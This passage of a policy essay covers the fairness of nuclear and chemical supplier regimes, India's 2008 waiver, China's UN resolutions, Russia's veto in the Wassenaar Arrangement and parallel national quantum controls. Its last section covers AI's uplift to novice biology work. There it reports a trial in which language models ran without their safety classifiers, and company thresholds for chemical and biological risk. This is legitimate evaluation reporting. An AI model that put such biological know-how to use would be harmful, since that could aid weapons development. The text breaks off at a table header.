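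Critics still call the regimes cartels. They complain that the countries affected by the rules have no vote on them, that participating states deliberate in secret, that the rules favor those states' own industries, and that exceptions go to their allies. Each complaint needs its own answer. Publishing a control list, for example, doesn't give other governments a vote on it. The complaints also affect whether export controls are a useful stopgap, because governments that think the rules are unfair may refuse to apply them or to negotiate the treaty that should come next.

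### The promise of peaceful trade

Critics usually begin by citing the treaties. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". It also commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention make very similar promises about biology and chemicals.

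Governments disagree about what Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty entitles states to, as Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) explain in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, argues that states have a right to equipment, training and technical support, and that restrictions on peaceful transfers are inconsistent with the treaty. The United States replies that the right is conditional, and that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aim of preventing proliferation. France has argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items, but added that the Nuclear Suppliers Group might need to review its rules to avoid restricting those items too strictly.

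Suppliers have the better argument about any single sale because, as SIPRI (2024) points out, none of the three treaties obliges a party to transfer technology. But a promise to facilitate trade must set some limit on refusals, and if a supplier group routinely refused to sell to treaty parties with good records, that would be hard to reconcile with the promise.

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention is harder to apply than Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the bioweapons convention has no inspectors. A country that wants a reactor can reassure the seller by accepting IAEA inspection, but there is no comparable option for one that wants fermenters. Disputes over sharing vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic added to the ill feeling. In 2022 the convention's parties agreed to develop a mechanism to implement Article X.

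### Rules without a vote

The Non-Aligned Movement says that "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" would deal with proliferation better than supplier groups do. Its case is stronger now than in 1975, because the regimes' lists have spread far beyond their participants. In 2015 the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group reported that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists. Many of these governments now license their own exports under rules they did not help write.

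A vote in the group can help a country win exceptions that outsiders do not get, as a 2011 change to the group's guidelines shows. The suppliers decided that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have an additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to a country's sites and records. Argentina and Brazil, both members of the group, had not concluded one, and Brazil considered it an unnecessary burden while the nuclear powers were doing so little to disarm. The new text accepts a regional inspection arrangement as an alternative, apparently meaning the one the two countries already had. Egypt also rejects the additional protocol as a condition of trade, but it does not belong to the group and got no such alternative.

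Suppliers reply that every country may decide what it sells. This is a good answer for one exporter acting alone but a weaker one for a group, because a buyer refused by one seller can normally go to another, and the no-undercut rule is meant to make that harder. The cartel charge is fair to that extent, although the suppliers do not fix prices or divide up customers.

Defenders also argue that a UN body would be slower. Maletta and colleagues think such a body would probably need consensus too, and would struggle even more than the regimes to keep up with technology. That is probably right, and it is a good reason for a few suppliers to act first after a shock, though a less convincing one for leaving everyone else without a vote fifty years later.

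### Secret deliberations

The Indian researcher Rajiv Nayan wrote that people questioned the Australia Group's legitimacy in its early years because of its "informal and somewhat secretive existence" (Nayan (2008), in *Australia Group*). Outsiders could not tell whom the members were refusing to supply or why.

Members say they keep their discussions private because they discuss particular buyers, and publicity would warn those buyers that they were being watched. The groups also publish much more than they used to. The Nuclear Suppliers Group explains each change to its lists, and the Australia Group publishes the factors it considers before listing an item. However, Brockmann notes that the Australia Group offers outsiders very little practical guidance beyond a handbook that the United States produces. Since 2022 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has several times failed to agree even on a public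 statement after its annual meeting.

The need to protect investigations justifies secrecy about individual cases, but it doesn't explain why the Nuclear Suppliers Group neither collects nor publishes figures on how many licences its participants grant and refuse. In 2022 the group stated that its participants had refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals involved countries with nuclear programs outside safeguards. If true, this is a strong defence against the group's critics, but outsiders cannot check it.

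The EU does publish some figures. Its member states refused 813 licences for dual-use exports in 2022, worth 0.04 percent of all the goods the EU sold to the rest of the world. The percentage offers limited reassurance because it compares refusals with total exports, most of which need no dual-use licence, and leaves out buyers who gave up before anyone applied.

### Advantages for members' industries

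Nayan also reports the harshest version of the complaint about industry, that Western countries formed such clubs "to throttle economic development of third world countries". Saudi Arabia put it more mildly in 2022, when it opposed agreements outside the NPT that keep developing countries from technology they need.

Suppliers cite studies of why countries succeed or fail in building nuclear power. Maletta and colleagues report that these studies mostly point to domestic politics, economics and shocks such as nuclear accidents, and tend not to mention export controls. Suppliers also cite trade data showing that countries with export controls trade more in advanced and dual-use goods. That correlation is weak evidence, because a country that already trades heavily in such goods has more reason to adopt controls.

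The history of the regimes is better evidence against the charge that suppliers deliberately held back poor countries' industries. Commercial interests usually pushed governments to sell more. France and West Germany resisted stricter nuclear rules partly to protect their exports, and Emerson fought to deliver its inverters to Pakistan. If supplier governments had been trying to hold back those industries, they would not have needed to put so much pressure on their own firms.

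The complaint is stronger against recent national controls on advanced chips. American officials have defended these controls on military grounds, but SIPRI notes that the same officials have also described export controls as a way to stay ahead of other countries in key technologies. When a government uses the regimes and also promotes its own industry with similar tools, outsiders will struggle to tell which purpose a given refusal to export serves.

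### India's exemption

The complaint about favoritism is the hardest to answer, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group made its largest exception for India, the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Since 1992 the group had required full-scope safeguards of any buyer that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. India could not meet this condition without opening its weapons program to inspectors. On 6 September 2008 the group's 45 governments waived the condition for India, allowing members to sell it nuclear fuel, reactors and related dual-use goods for civilian sites under IAEA safeguards, while India kept its military sites closed.

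The waiver grew out of a deal that President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced in July 2005. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards and sign an additional protocol. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, follow the suppliers' guidelines and not spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under its separation plan, 14 of 22 power reactors would come under inspection.

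Supporters argued that India would never give up its weapons, so it was better to inspect part of its program and bind it to the export rules than to keep it outside. India also had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology, unlike Pakistan. These were serious reasons, but Washington also wanted India as a partner in Asia, and France and Russia hoped to sell it reactors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest and wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested another weapon. They gave way under heavy American pressure, after India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test. The final text provides for consultations but not automatic termination.

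Critics objected that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. They also thought the arrangement was unfair to countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful trade, since India now got much of that trade while keeping its weapons. The NPT's parties had endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply at their 1995 conference. Suppliers often cite the treaty's conferences to support their rules, but they set this requirement aside for India.

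Pakistan wanted the same treatment, and Washington refused. China supplied Pakistan instead. It had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, after agreeing to build two power reactors at Chashma, and the group's rules exempt existing contracts. In 2010 China confirmed it would build two more there, and said they were covered by an agreement it made before joining the group. The United States disagreed, but the group had no way to stop the sale. China later built two larger reactors near Karachi, and construction of a fifth at Chashma began in December 2024. All these reactors are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan's nuclear program as a whole is not.

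The Indian exemption made these sales easier to defend, because the United States could hardly insist on the rule after arranging an exception for its own partner. But the exemption doesn't fully explain the sales. China and Pakistan had been discussing further reactors before 2008, and China had strategic reasons to help India's rival.

The same quarrel has kept India out of the group. President Obama endorsed India's membership in November 2010. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. When the participating states met in Seoul that June, China insisted that members should belong to the NPT and that any exception should apply to all outsiders equally. Several other governments also wanted general criteria before they considered India. A draft from December 2016 proposed nine commitments for applicants outside the treaty, but the group never adopted it. Because membership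 requires consensus, whichever of India and Pakistan joined first could block the other. India, the main beneficiary of the group's favoritism, still follows rules it has no vote on.

### China's resolutions at the United Nations

China has combined the old complaints in a series of non-binding UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology. Support for the resolutions has grown. The votes come from Maletta and colleagues, and the dates from the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024).

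| Adopted | For | Against | Abstained | Notable content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views |
| 7 December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | Regimes should be "open to participation by all states" |
| 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | Regimes should be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |

All three express concern about "undue" restrictions on peaceful trade. The 2024 text adds that these restrictions are increasing, and that governments are trying to impose unlawful unilateral measures through the regimes. But China has reduced its demands for changing the regimes. In 2022 it wanted General Assembly negotiations on a universal framework and a UN working group on peaceful uses. By 2024 it had dropped both proposals, and the resolution suggested only that governments might formulate "guiding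 principles". The milder wording and Chinese lobbying probably both helped to win votes. At a summit in Beijing that September, 53 African governments promised their support.

Many Western governments think the real target is US restrictions on chip sales to China. They are probably right about China's motive, but that does not explain why other governments voted in favor. SIPRI suggests that many developing countries were expressing older grievances, perhaps more about sanctions and national export controls than about the regimes.

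The General Assembly adopted a fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. After the committee vote in October, China's foreign ministry had said the resolution urged governments to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). After the final vote, the ministry's spokesman said the resolution had passed by a large margin, without giving figures, and criticised the abuse of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain" (Wan and Cao, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*).

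### Possible remedies

Publishing control lists helps governments that could not monitor every new technology themselves. It partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't give those governments a say in what the lists contain.

Adherence has the same limit. Six states have declared that they follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines: India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. The Missile Technology Control Regime has four adherents. Kazakhstan was the Australia Group's only adherent until Albania and Montenegro followed later in 2025. Brockmann suggests that governments may see adherence as second-class membership, and the Australia Group has made clear that it does not lead automatically to full membership. The group also describes the benefits of adherence only vaguely. Regular consultation on draft changes to the control lists would make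 adherence more attractive without giving adherents a veto.

Wider membership is the only one of these remedies that gives outsiders a vote. It has also let countries with some sympathy for the critics chair meetings. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have all recently chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and South Africa's chair promised special consideration for developing countries' needs. However, every new participant can block decisions. A regime could make blocking harder by giving up consensus, but governments might then ignore rules they had voted against.

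The UN Security Council took a different approach in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. President Bush had asked for the resolution the previous September, according to the Acronym Institute. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, all states are legally bound to have effective controls on exports and on goods passing through their territory. The Council also tried to reassure critics by affirming in the preamble, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), that preventing proliferation "should not hamper" peaceful cooperation and that peaceful goals should not be a cover for proliferation. China's 2024 resolution repeats both points in nearly the same words.

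Brockmann credits Resolution 1540 with making export controls more widely accepted. After its adoption in 2004, it was much harder to argue that licensing sensitive exports was just a Western habit. But the Security Council has only fifteen members, five of them with vetoes, so most governments had no vote on the duty to control exports either. Few countries can write a technical control list from scratch, so most borrowed the regimes' lists. The resolution made export controls more legitimate, but it also gave the regimes more influence over countries that do not belong to them.

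### Whether resentment reduces compliance

Few of the governments that criticise the regimes as unfair seem to be abandoning their rules, which suggests that perceived unfairness does little to reduce compliance. Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates voted for all three of China's resolutions between 2021 and 2024 while declaring that they followed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Kazakhstan, an adherent of the Australia Group, also voted for all three. Brazil voted for the 2024 resolution just after chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group. SIPRI found few if any signs that the resolutions had harmed the regimes' practical work, and judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had done far more damage.

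Governments can resent the regimes and still have reasons to follow their rules. They have a legal duty under Resolution 1540, and foreign companies may be more willing to sell them advanced goods if they have reliable controls. Many also don't want their neighbors to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Ford, a former American official, argues that even rival great powers still share this last interest, so he thinks the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes remain viable. He is less hopeful about controls on missiles and advanced conventional weapons, where the rivals are often trying to hold each other back.

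This evidence is weak because it mostly concerns votes and laws, and a government can adopt a control list and then do little to enforce it, as West Germany did. A better test would compare how often critics and supporters of the regimes inspect shipments and prosecute firms. SIPRI also warns that developing countries could lose interest in the training programs that have helped spread the lists, though it has not observed this happening.

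Resentment has probably hurt the suppliers more when they needed other countries' agreement than when they only had to refuse a sale. The dispute over the Australia Group made a verification protocol for biological weapons harder to negotiate. Egypt still refuses to accept the additional protocol as a condition of cooperation, and India's exemption has left the suppliers with less standing to tell Egypt that the rules are the same for everyone.

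## The Wassenaar Arrangement and controls adopted around Russia's veto

Russia, which helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement, has caused it more trouble than the countries it leaves out. The consensus rule lets Russia block any addition to the control lists, and it has blocked several since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Other participants have put the blocked entries into their own laws instead. Their experience is the best evidence so far on whether a smaller group of willing states can keep controls up to date when a regime cannot.

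### Why the founders included Russia

By 1992 CoCom had few communist states left to keep technology from, and its members created a 42-country forum with their former adversaries to relax the restrictions step by step. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents met in Vancouver and agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. That November the 17 CoCom members began negotiating a successor, according to NTI.

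CoCom closed at the end of March 1994, but the founders of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, did not reach agreement until December 1995. The former CoCom members had promised one another to keep restricting technology transfers in the meantime, but for those twenty months they had no common body in which to update the rules. The Arrangement's founding document, the Initial Elements, followed in July 1996. Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, told the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty in *General Debate Statement* that the Arrangement had 33 founding states. A chapter published by the World Trade Organization lists Russia among them.

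Including Russia meant accepting weaker rules than CoCom's. The new body could hardly name Russia as a target, so it named none. Its stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and technology, and each government judges for itself what is destabilising. Participants could no longer veto each other's exports. A narrower list of dual-use technology replaced CoCom's industrial list, and the Initial Elements state that the Arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions". NTI warned that so much national discretion could lead participants to apply the controls in increasingly different ways. The United States wanted Russia to stop selling arms to Iran before it joined, and in June 1995 Russia promised to sign no new contracts.

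Admitting Russia, even with a veto, was a reasonable bargain in 1995. Russia was one of the world's largest arms exporters, and a group that tried to restrain arms sales without it would have left a huge supplier outside, as the MTCR's founders did when they began without the Soviet Union.

The consensus rule made the bargain easier to accept because a government that can block any decision risks little by joining. Kissinger offered the rule to France in 1975 for the same reason. But members keep this protection even when relations get worse. CSIS reports that Russia now values its seat partly for the status and partly to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it", which is much the same assurance that made it safe for Russia to join.

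### What the veto stops

The Arrangement still functions. At the end of November 2022, nine months after the invasion, participants met in Vienna and agreed on new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion. Russia and Ukraine remain among the 42 participants. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the participants updated entries that year on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

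Most of these were adjustments to technologies that governments had controlled for years. Participants have had more trouble agreeing on new entries. In its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission explains that the regimes made few changes to their lists in 2024 because Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult. SIPRI likewise says that a Russian veto kept the Arrangement from agreeing on several additions. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which objections were technical and which were political. Russia does have a reason to object, since it would expect other participants to use any new entry against it first.

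Governments have responded to Russia in two ways, which are easy to confuse because many of the same countries took part in both. They restricted exports to Russia, including a great many ordinary goods, to punish and weaken it. They also adopted the list entries that Russia had blocked, which cover a few advanced technologies and apply to buyers almost everywhere.

### The coalition against Russia

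The United States and the EU announced broad export restrictions within two days of the invasion. Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea adopted similar ones over the following days and weeks. The coalition eventually had 39 members, including each of the 27 EU states, Taiwan, Switzerland and Norway. It did not need permission from the Wassenaar Arrangement, because each country in the Arrangement decides its own exports and may refuse to sell to another member.

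The first restrictions covered semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment, lasers, sensors, and navigation and aircraft equipment. In May 2022 the European Commission also removed Russia from the general authorisations that let firms export some dual-use items without an individual licence (*Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). Investigators then took apart Russian missiles and drones and found ordinary commercial chips, many of them too simple for any dual-use list. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan responded with a common list of the goods that Russia's arms makers most needed. It grew to 50 customs codes, starting with integrated circuits.

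The United States used its own law to keep the group together. It required a licence for many foreign-made goods bound for Russia if their makers had used American technology, but it exempted countries that adopted similar controls. Manufacturers in an exempt country, such as Japan or Germany, had to deal only with their own government, which gave partners a commercial reason to match the American rules. The United States used the same method again in 2024.

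The coalition acted much faster than the regimes usually do, partly because its members changed the rules for one destination using their existing control lists and needed few new technical definitions. They also agreed about the threat, which no supplier regime that includes Russia could have done.

Russian imports of the restricted goods fell sharply in 2022 and then mostly recovered, as middlemen in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates took over the trade. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated in January 2024 that Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield had been only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. Many of these goods came from companies based in coalition countries, even when the last seller was elsewhere.

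Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, while its prices for the same kinds of goods sold to other countries rose by 9 percent. A given budget therefore bought Russia about 40 percent less than if its prices had also risen by 9 percent. The estimate is rough because average prices in customs data also rise when a buyer switches to better models, but a difference this large probably reflects the cost of evading the controls.

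Whether the controls succeeded depends on their purpose. They made Russia spend more on each weapon and wait while its buyers found new routes in 2022, but they did not cut Russia off. A government at war will pay nearly double for a chip that is a tiny part of a missile's cost. Outside suppliers and middlemen also limited the controls' effect, as they had with missile and centrifuge controls.

SIPRI found that Western governments also coordinated their arms embargoes on Russia less closely in 2025 because American policy had changed. The EU has continued to tighten its controls without waiting for the United States. On 25 November 2026 it tightened export restrictions on 15 more Russian entities, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). It also removed one entity from the list after receiving credible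 assurances that the entity would stop selling sensitive goods to Russia.

### How quantum computers became a controlled item

Controls on quantum computers are an example of the other response. These machines use the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot do in any useful time. Governments worry that quantum computers could eventually break common forms of encryption or help to design military materials. Participants in the Arrangement discussed controls on them but could not reach consensus. NTI reports that the December 2024 plenary could only note that governments were continuing to act nationally.

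Many of them had acted by then. Most of the dates in the table come from CSIS, which gives either the day a government announced a rule or the day it took effect.

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2024 | France | National controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 1 April 2024 | Britain | Controls take effect |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing added to its list |
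| 1 July 2024 | Italy | National list with controls on quantum technologies |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Controls, with an exemption for partners |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Controls expanded to quantum computing |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union | Common control for all 27 member states |

A few governments had started even earlier. According to Hogan Lovells' *New export controls*, Spain adopted national controls on emerging technologies in 2023, and Dutch controls on certain semiconductor exports took effect that September.

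The British case shows how fast a single government can move once it has decided to act. According to the UK Government's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a minister made the regulations on 7 March 2024 and laid them before Parliament four days later, and they took effect on 1 April. Besides finished quantum computers, they covered components, software and technology for them, along with cryogenic cooling systems and special signal amplifiers, according to Cooley's *UK introduces export controls for emerging technologies* (2024). Many quantum computers work only at temperatures close to absolute zero, so a buyer who cannot import a complete machine may still want the cooling equipment to build one.

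The national rules were also very similar. The British and American entries both start at 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and both set a stricter limit on errors for small machines than for large ones. The two governments are unlikely to have chosen the same threshold independently. SIPRI says that states adopted controls on items already "proposed and discussed" within the Arrangement, which explains the similarity. Russia could keep an entry off the common list, but other members could still use the wording in their national rules.

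The parallel controls depend on the regime more than they appear to, because Wassenaar participants had already done much of the technical work on thresholds together. That work takes the most effort in drafting a new entry. Governments starting without such a forum would probably take longer or produce inconsistent entries.

### The American exemption

The American rule of 6 September 2024 rewarded governments for adopting the same controls. A US company normally needs a licence to export a listed quantum computer, but under the rule it needs none if the buyer's country has an equivalent control. The United States gives up little by this, because anyone who wants to re-export the machine will need a licence from the buyer's government.

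CSIS counts eleven countries that could benefit at first (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 technologies. Some countries did not qualify for every technology because they had adopted only part of the set. Thea Kendler, a US Commerce Department official, said the purpose was to develop controls "alongside like-minded partners".

Unlike a regime that requires consensus, the exemption lets governments join when they are ready, one technology at a time, so a reluctant government doesn't hold up the others. It also gives exporters in partner countries, who depend on American parts, a reason to lobby for controls they might otherwise oppose. But the United States alone decides whether another country's control is equivalent. A partner that disagrees has no vote or forum for objecting, and a later administration can change the rule without consulting anyone. CSIS warns that Washington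 may go back to applying American law directly to foreign companies if partners don't adopt matching controls.

### The common European lists

The EU had a particular reason to want common rules. Dual-use goods mostly move freely between its member states, so a firm could send a component from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, gave this example in 2024 when he argued for uniform controls. Industry groups also wanted uniformity. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, asked governments to implement the discussed proposals whatever Russia did, and the American chamber of commerce in Brussels said smaller companies had difficulty with conflicting national rules.

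Under EU law, the Commission may update the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. This seemed to rule out an update, because the Arrangement had agreed on nothing. The Commission suggested a way around this in a White Paper of January 2024, which Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* summarises. The law refers to commitments that states have *accepted* as members, and does not say that the whole regime must have agreed to them.

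Member states used that reading on 23 May 2025, when they informed the Commission that all of them, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", had accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission adopted a new list on 8 September. It was published on 14 November, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, and took effect the next day. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual use technologies*, citing the Financial Times, describes this as the first time since the 2022 invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

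The argument is clever but a little strained. Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it cannot have accepted anything as a participant. And if any group of participants can create a "commitment" by agreeing among themselves, the phrase in the law no longer limits the Commission much. The practical safeguards were that all 27 governments had to agree and that the Council and the European Parliament had two months to object.

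The EU used the same method again in 2026, which suggests that it is becoming routine. On 14 September the Commission announced a list that combined changes agreed in three regimes during 2025 with other commitments that member states had accepted on their own. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions include equipment for inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking, some advanced computing chips, and 3D printers for explosives and propellants. The list took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) shows that officials had been discussing drafts since January, so even a routine update took about ten months.

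Britain, which is outside the EU, followed closely. In its *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade separates changes that the regimes agreed in 2025 from controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. It attributes the second group to Britain's "wider international commitments" without naming a regime. The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, and they were due to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a copy of the updated notice.

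### Expelling Russia, replacing the regime or working in parallel

The Arrangement has no procedure for expelling Russia, which would be the simplest remedy. Expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 participants, including Russia. CSIS could find few precedents in other organisations, and the one it offers is the South American trade bloc Mercosur's suspension of Venezuela in 2016. Venezuela had far fewer allies in Mercosur than Russia has in the Arrangement. An attempt to expel Russia might also drive out participants that have stayed on good terms with Moscow, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several" framework.

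The willing states could instead leave and form a new regime. Some have suggested a small one built around the G7, with other important technology producers such as South Korea and the Netherlands. Two Swedish industry associations proposed that the EU set up its own. A small group would agree more easily and might share sensitive information more freely. But many countries, including non-members such as Singapore and Israel, have written the Wassenaar lists into their laws. If the Arrangement collapsed, they would have to decide whose list to follow. India and Turkey, both current participants, might not join a Western replacement. European governments also worry that China would see a new body as aimed at it, much as CoCom was aimed at the Soviet Union.

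Parallel controls avoid a fight over membership. Participants keep using the Arrangement for controls Russia accepts and adopt the rest themselves. Governments have chosen this course, and it is probably the best of the three, because the Arrangement still produces useful updates and leaving it would not make any new control easier to adopt. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle any of the regimes. The case for a new body would strengthen if Russia began to block routine updates too, since the common list would gradually become obsolete.

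### The price of going around the veto

Parallel controls, even the slow European ones, were a clear gain over waiting out a Russian veto that has no time limit. But they were hardly quicker than working with Russia used to be, when a new Wassenaar entry could take up to three years. Britain put its regulations into effect less than four weeks after making them, but that was two years after the invasion. The EU's common control on quantum computers came more than 21 months after the French one.

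Parallel controls are also uneven because countries adopt them one by one, whereas every participant in a regime has promised to apply the entries it adopts. A determined buyer can exploit the gaps. India belongs to the Arrangement but was not among the countries that first qualified for the American exemption. Norway's government admitted that its own controls would work only if as many countries as possible adopted the same ones. Even inside the EU, the common list has not replaced national ones. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published another compilation of them in July 2026. Member states may require a licence for an item on another member's list, but they do not have to.

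Governments also lose some shared information, because participants have no duty to notify one another when they refuse to license a quantum computer as long as such computers are not on the common list. The loss is limited because the Arrangement never had a strict no-undercut rule. A government that approves a sale another has refused need only report it afterwards. Governments may also prefer to discuss suspicious buyers without Russian officials present. EU members can warn one another under their own regulation, but Britain, Japan and the United States need separate arrangements with them.

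Dependence on Washington is a more serious weakness. In 2022 and 2024 the United States got other governments to match its controls partly by exempting those that did. That works as long as American policy is steady and its partners trust it. Coordination over Russia loosened in 2025, which shows what can happen when American policy is not steady. European governments can now update their list without American agreement, which gives them some protection, but a European control on chipmaking equipment is much less effective if American or Japanese firms are allowed to sell the same machine.

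The parallel controls also look more like the work of a bloc than the Wassenaar lists do. Molnár calls those lists "a public good" that any country may use, and the Arrangement regularly discusses them with 45 countries outside it. Governments in Africa or Southeast Asia can adopt them without appearing to take sides, because Russia, India and South Africa have all approved them. A list agreed among American allies, much of it concerned with chipmaking, is harder to present as neutral.

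China already treats such measures as hostile, and it has export controls of its own. On 24 July 2026 its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). The ministry said it was responding to the EU's sanctions on 14 companies in mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia. The ban was therefore a response to the coalition's restrictions rather than the new list entries, but China could respond to a European ban on chipmaking equipment in the same way. Chinese suppliers provide many materials that European firms need, so each further control now carries some risk of retaliation.

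The Arrangement scheduled its next plenary for December 2026 in Vienna. If Russia dropped its objections there, governments could add the quantum and chipmaking entries to the common list with little work, since the texts already exist and the largest producers already apply them. That would extend the controls to participants that have stayed out, such as India, and restore the duty to report refusals. But Russia has little reason to agree, because it already faces these restrictions from the countries that make most of this equipment, and its veto leaves the other participants free to sell.

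## Controls on chemicals, DNA and laboratory equipment as AI spreads knowledge

Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but not to the Australia Group, so the Australia Group should find it easier to agree on controls for a new danger. AI may be such a danger, because a chatbot that can coach a beginner through laboratory work might give individuals and small groups some of the expertise that used to take years of training.

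The argument for supplier controls is that if AI makes expertise widely available, governments can no longer rely on a lack of knowledge to stop people from making chemical or biological weapons. Anyone making one would still need materials and equipment, which a chatbot can't provide. Exporting countries already control many of these through the Australia Group, so they could act sooner than a treaty conference. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) urges Australia to lead as it did after Iraq's chemical attacks, and to make AI a priority for the group.

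### How much AI helps beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The participants worked alone on tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

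Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent) and got further through almost every step the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from a one-quarter reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

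The result applies to the models available that summer. The AI group could use OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4 series and reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. All the models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the public would probably have got less help from the same models.

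The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved a lot since.

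Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

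These assessments are consistent with the trial, because Anthropic was judging what a model might make possible, while Hong and colleagues measured what beginners managed to do with earlier models. The models of late 2026 presumably help beginners more than those of mid-2025 did, but neither source shows by how much.

### Whether materials are the remaining barrier

The trial gave participants the materials they needed and a laboratory that was already set up, but 144 of the 153 still did not finish. In mid-2025, then, a lack of practical skill was enough to stop most beginners, and materials were not the only barrier left. It is unknown how much harder the task would have been for people who also had to find suppliers.

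Controls on materials are still attractive, partly because they don't depend on where the buyer's knowledge came from. A supplier that checks its customers may stop a trained scientist as well as a beginner using a chatbot. If AI and automation gradually reduce the need for practical skill, checks on materials will become more important.

But easier access to expertise could also weaken these controls. Past weapons programs got around export denials by finding substitutes or learning to make the missing item, and both require knowledge. Controls are likely to last longest on items that few firms make and that even an expert buyer would struggle to replace. Much biology laboratory equipment, however, is ordinary and has thousands of legitimate buyers.

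### What the existing controls cover

| Item | Suppliers | Australia Group list | Sales inside one country | Screening rules in 2026 |
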